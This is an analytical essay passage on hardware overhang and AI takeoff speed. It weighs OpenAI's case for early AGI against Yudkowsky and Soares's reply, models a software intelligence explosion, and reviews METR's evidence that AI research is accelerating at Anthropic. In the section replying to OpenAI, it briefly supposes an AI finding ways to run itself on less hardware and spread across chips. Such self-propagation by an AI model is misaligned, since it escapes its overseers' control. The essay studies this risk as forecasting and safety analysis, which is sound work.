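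Alexander didn't expect a long wait after the discovery. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. Any large laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

But Alexander also predicted that progress would continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. That would happen only if the new method were roughly as good as the old one when developers switched. A method whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's seems to have, could start far ahead if developers first tried it in a very large training run.

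He thought laboratories wouldn't risk much on new paradigms while language models kept improving. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had. Their clusters would keep growing while those proposals waited, so the longer a good proposal had been waiting, the more compute it would get in its first serious trial.

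## Whether gradual scaling has removed the overhang

One possible remedy for a hardware overhang is to build AI sooner. OpenAI made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It reported that, of the four combinations of early or late AGI and slow or fast takeoff, many people at the company thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was safest. OpenAI also thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely, because less spare hardware would have built up.

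A slow takeoff would give researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment. It would also give governments time to write rules and the public time to get used to each new system while the stakes were fairly low. But OpenAI conceded that an AGI able to speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably end fast.

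Developers have since built AI about as quickly as they could, but this has removed only part of the overhang. Language-model developers have little room left to enlarge their training runs suddenly. They still have far more hardware than they need to run a finished model, so they can run many copies of it, although fewer if each copy reasons at length. Their data centres have also greatly increased the hardware available to any better algorithm found later.

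### Room for larger training runs

The hundredfold larger training run that Andy Jones considered affordable in 2020 would have cost about $500 million. Based on the trend in training compute, the largest runs of 2026 use around 10^27 FLOP. Such a run costs about $1.9 billion on H100s that rent for $2.74 an hour and reach 40% of their peak speed. A run a hundred times larger would cost $190 billion, which even the richest technology companies would struggle to pay.

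They would also struggle to find the chips. If OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for 100 days, it could have done about six times as much computation as a 10^27 FLOP run requires, but it would have had to stop serving customers and running all other experiments. All the AI chips then running in the world could have done about 55 times as much as such a run requires in the same 100 days.

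Some overhang remains because developers normally use only part of their hardware for a final training run. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a company that used all its hardware for one run would get roughly the model it would otherwise have trained a little over a year later. This jump is much smaller than the one Jones thought possible in 2020, though it could still be a shock if the model crossed some important threshold.

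### Models that reason at length

The surplus left after training is harder to use up. After training, the cluster in the earlier example could run about a million copies of its model, but fewer if each copy has to write more text to do the same work.

A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, tries several solutions and checks them before answering. Engineers call this inference scaling, because the extra compute goes into running the model. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025; later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025) that rapid growth in the compute used to serve customers would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

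In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord described a model that had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which is roughly 40 million words, or about 50 million tokens. If a future model had to write this much to do what a person does in an hour, the training cluster, which can write 10.4 million tokens a second, could do the work of only about 750 people at a time.

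The cost changes just as much. At 2,000 tokens a second, an H100 running Llama 3 70B produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, which comes to about 38 cents per million tokens at October 2026 rents:

| Text needed for an hour of human work | Workers the cluster could replace | Chip rent for that work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 36,000 tokens (10 a second) | 1 million | 1.4 cents |
| 1 million tokens | 37,000 | 38 cents |
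| 50 million tokens | 750 | $19 |

In the last row, a model with ten times as many active parameters would cost about $190 an hour, more than most professionals earn. At 200 tokens a second, a single chain of 50 million tokens would also take almost three days, so the model could keep up with a person only by running about 70 chains in parallel. That works for trying many solutions at once, but not for reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

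An AI this expensive would enter the economy gradually, as OpenAI hoped, but for a different reason. Each hour of its work would use so much hardware that the AI could be rare even if hardware were plentiful. People would first use it for work where a good answer is worth thousands of dollars, such as drug design or AI research. Ord also expected access to become less equal, and pointed to a new OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one.

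The delay might be short, however. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, which is Dario Amodei's guess for language models, 750 artificial workers would become 3,000 after one year and a million after a little over five. Developers can also train a new model on the best answers an older one reached by long reasoning, so that the new model gives similar answers with less text. This is why Ord thought the effects depended on whether the extra compute went mainly to customers or to training inside the laboratory. If the laboratory does the long reasoning once, during training, the finished model may need so little compute that huge numbers of copies can run.

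Long reasoning also affects who could run the copies. Ord argued in both versions of his paper that it makes openly published models less important, though in the later version he qualified this with "somewhat". A person who downloaded or stole a model that needed 50 million tokens for an hour's work would still need a great many chips to get much out of it.

### Hardware waiting for a better algorithm

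Spending on language models has, however, increased the overhang for any algorithm not yet discovered. At the average growth rate Epoch AI reports, 3.3-fold a year, the world had about 30 times as much AI compute at the end of 2025 as in February 2023, when OpenAI published its argument. If compute grew another 2.7-fold in 2026, the total is now about 80 times as large. An algorithm discovered now could therefore run in about 80 times as many copies as in early 2023, however much compute each copy needs.

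Without the boom in language models, the increase would probably have been far smaller. Had AI compute only doubled every two years, it would have grown about fourfold over the same period. The extra factor of 20 came about because people found language models worth paying for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year when he wrote. Companies spend this revenue on more compute, which they use to build better models, which bring in more revenue.

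Investors have also begun to put large sums into other approaches. In March 2026, venture investors put about $1 billion into AMI Labs, a company co-founded by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. It is developing "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings change. In April, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, announced $1.1 billion in funding for systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text.

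Either company could rent about 42,000 H100s for a year by spending $1 billion entirely on compute. That is about 0.3% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so neither could compete with OpenAI at training large language models. But it might be far more than a new paradigm needs. If Steven Byrnes is right that ten H100s could train a brain-like AI in a couple of weeks, $1 billion would pay for about 100,000 attempts. If one succeeded, all the hardware that other companies had built for language models would already be in place.

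This spending makes it more likely that language models will reach AGI before another paradigm does, in which case the missing algorithm may never matter much. If language models stop improving before then, the same spending will have made the arrival of a rival paradigm more abrupt. OpenAI's argument is therefore most convincing to someone who is confident that scaling the present method will be enough.

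### The reply to OpenAI

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the whole strategy of racing ahead as "suicidal", because nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably want what their designers intend. Developers grow AIs by training them and don't design their motives piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares don't see how releasing more powerful AIs as early as possible would teach anyone to control those motives, even if each AI were too weak to kill everybody. Soares has argued that alignment research needs work done in sequence, so if AGI arrived sooner, adding researchers couldn't make up for the lost time.

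They also doubt that using most of the world's hardware would keep progress gradual. Intelligence may have thresholds at which a modest increase in ability has enormous consequences. Humans evolved from ape-like ancestors in small steps, but very quickly by evolutionary standards, and industrialisation was faster still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. An AI that filled a large part of the world's data centres might likewise be just clever enough to find ways to run itself on much less computing power.

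There still seems to be plenty of room for more efficient software. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about 100 watts. Even if a single H100 could run a human-level AI, it would draw about eleven times as much power as a person, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. Nobody knows how much of this difference better software could remove, since some of it comes from the way chips are made. Once training ended, the hardware used for it could also run copies of the AI.

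The supplement then discusses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2023 he used the overhang as a reason to move quickly, but he later pushed to build far more computing hardware. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's 2023 argument an excuse and treat the episode as a case study in how AI executives justify racing. Scott Alexander had been suspicious from the start. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI's statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat.

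Altman's later conduct is good evidence of how much weight he gave the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong. Someone who took it seriously might want to develop algorithms quickly and build chips slowly. OpenAI did both quickly, perhaps because language models can't improve much without more chips. If so, using up spare hardware requires a developer to keep buying more, and each purchase increases the number of copies of a later algorithm that could be run.

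The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that most of their objections apply to a late AGI as well. A threshold in intelligence would still exist in 2040, and an AI that crossed it then would have more chips to spread to. A training cluster would still become free when training ended, and it would probably be bigger. Unless people use the extra years to solve alignment or to limit hardware, waiting makes the eventual change more sudden. OpenAI also believed its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, researchers would learn more in a year with nearly human-level AIs than in a year without them.

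The disagreement is therefore about how much more a year during takeoff is worth than a year before it. Suppose that racing brings AGI forward by ten years and lengthens the takeoff from one year to three. Researchers gain two years to study powerful AIs but lose ten years of earlier preparation, so racing helps only if a year during takeoff is worth more than five years before it. That could be true if researchers would spend most of the earlier years studying systems unlike the dangerous ones, but it is hard to believe if companies are under the most pressure to hurry during takeoff. Racing also may not lengthen the takeoff at all if AIs can quickly improve their own software.

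### Copies that find more room for copies

Once AIs can do AI research, they may increase the number of copies of themselves that a fixed set of chips can run. Each efficiency gain lets the same chips run more copies, which may find the next gain sooner. This loop can accelerate without a sudden breakthrough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought analysed it in 2025 and called the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

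Software improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Suppose a company's AIs take a year to double the efficiency of their software, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. If the next doubling takes twice as much work, it also takes a year. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, and each later one takes less time than the one before.

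Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. With a first doubling that takes a year, the results are:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times as many copies) |
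|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times | 0.63 | 18 months | 113 years |

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above one. For the number of copies, the most relevant evidence is about how much compute a system needs to run. One of their examples is image recognition, where the compute needed to run a network of a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months.

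Eth and Davidson then considered two obstacles. If more AI researchers share the same chips, they can't all run large experiments, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. They replied that efficiency gains also mean experiments and training runs need less computing power. A company that became four times more efficient could train a model of the same quality in a quarter of the time, but it would forgo the better model it could have trained in the full time. They thought the obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, and that the first fully automated AI researchers could produce far more advanced systems within months.

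Forethought's later work on scale-dependent algorithms casts doubt on the estimate of r, because it found that efficiency doubled every seven months along the largest training runs but every 13 months at a fixed small scale. If the slower rate applies to a world with a fixed number of chips, r falls by almost half, and would stay above one only if the usual measure put it above about 1.9. This correction may be too large, because companies with fixed hardware could still do training runs of today's size, which are far larger than those at which anyone has measured the slower rate.

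### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

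Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

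Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them.

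The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz noted that one unusually large step, Claude Mythos, could explain the results from the public models alone, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

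Humans still do an essential part of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". According to a September 2026 Fortune report, OpenAI said its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But it said people still chose the research priorities, and agents had needed human help at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

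### How much faster the researchers are

To double the pace of overall progress, researchers have to become more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that progress comes from growing training compute as well as better software. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.

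Cotra raised this to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her guess was close to the speed-up of about twelve that Anthropic's staff informally reported for their own work. She compared it to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, which is worth much more than ten ordinary colleagues. If the effect compounds as models improve, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

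Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) had reached a lower figure in July with a different method. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and found that in every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. People may well write more code than they need when it takes almost no effort to produce.

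Karthik Tadepalli objected that these calculations leave out experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he used Greenblatt's version of the earlier research formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experimental compute. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast with labour alone requires 5.3 times as much labour. If experimental compute grows by the same factor as labour, each needs to grow only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's confidence that training compute was not the cause doesn't rule out experimental compute, which is separate.

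Anthropic's acceleration happened while the industry was adding chips very quickly, so it doesn't show that a company with no new chips could do the same, as an explosion on fixed hardware would require. If Tadepalli is right, such a company's artificial researchers would be left waiting for experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure, so better benchmarks may not resolve the dispute soon.

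METR's figures also don't measure how many copies of an AI a given chip can run. A company can use better software to make each AI cheaper to run or more capable, and benchmark scores mostly reflect capability. Anthropic could double its pace of progress even if each new model cost more to run than the last, especially if the models reasoned for longer.

AI systems that do research might also find the missing algorithm themselves. They mostly run at large companies, so the discoverer would probably be a company that already had hundreds of thousands of chips and would not have to look for money and machines as a small team would. The discovery would also come earlier, when there was less hardware. If AI research brought it forward from 2032 to 2028, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, existing chips could run only about a forty-sixth as many copies on the first day as in 2032. But if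 the same AI systems then made the algorithm 46 times more efficient within a few months, they would cancel the benefit of finding it early.
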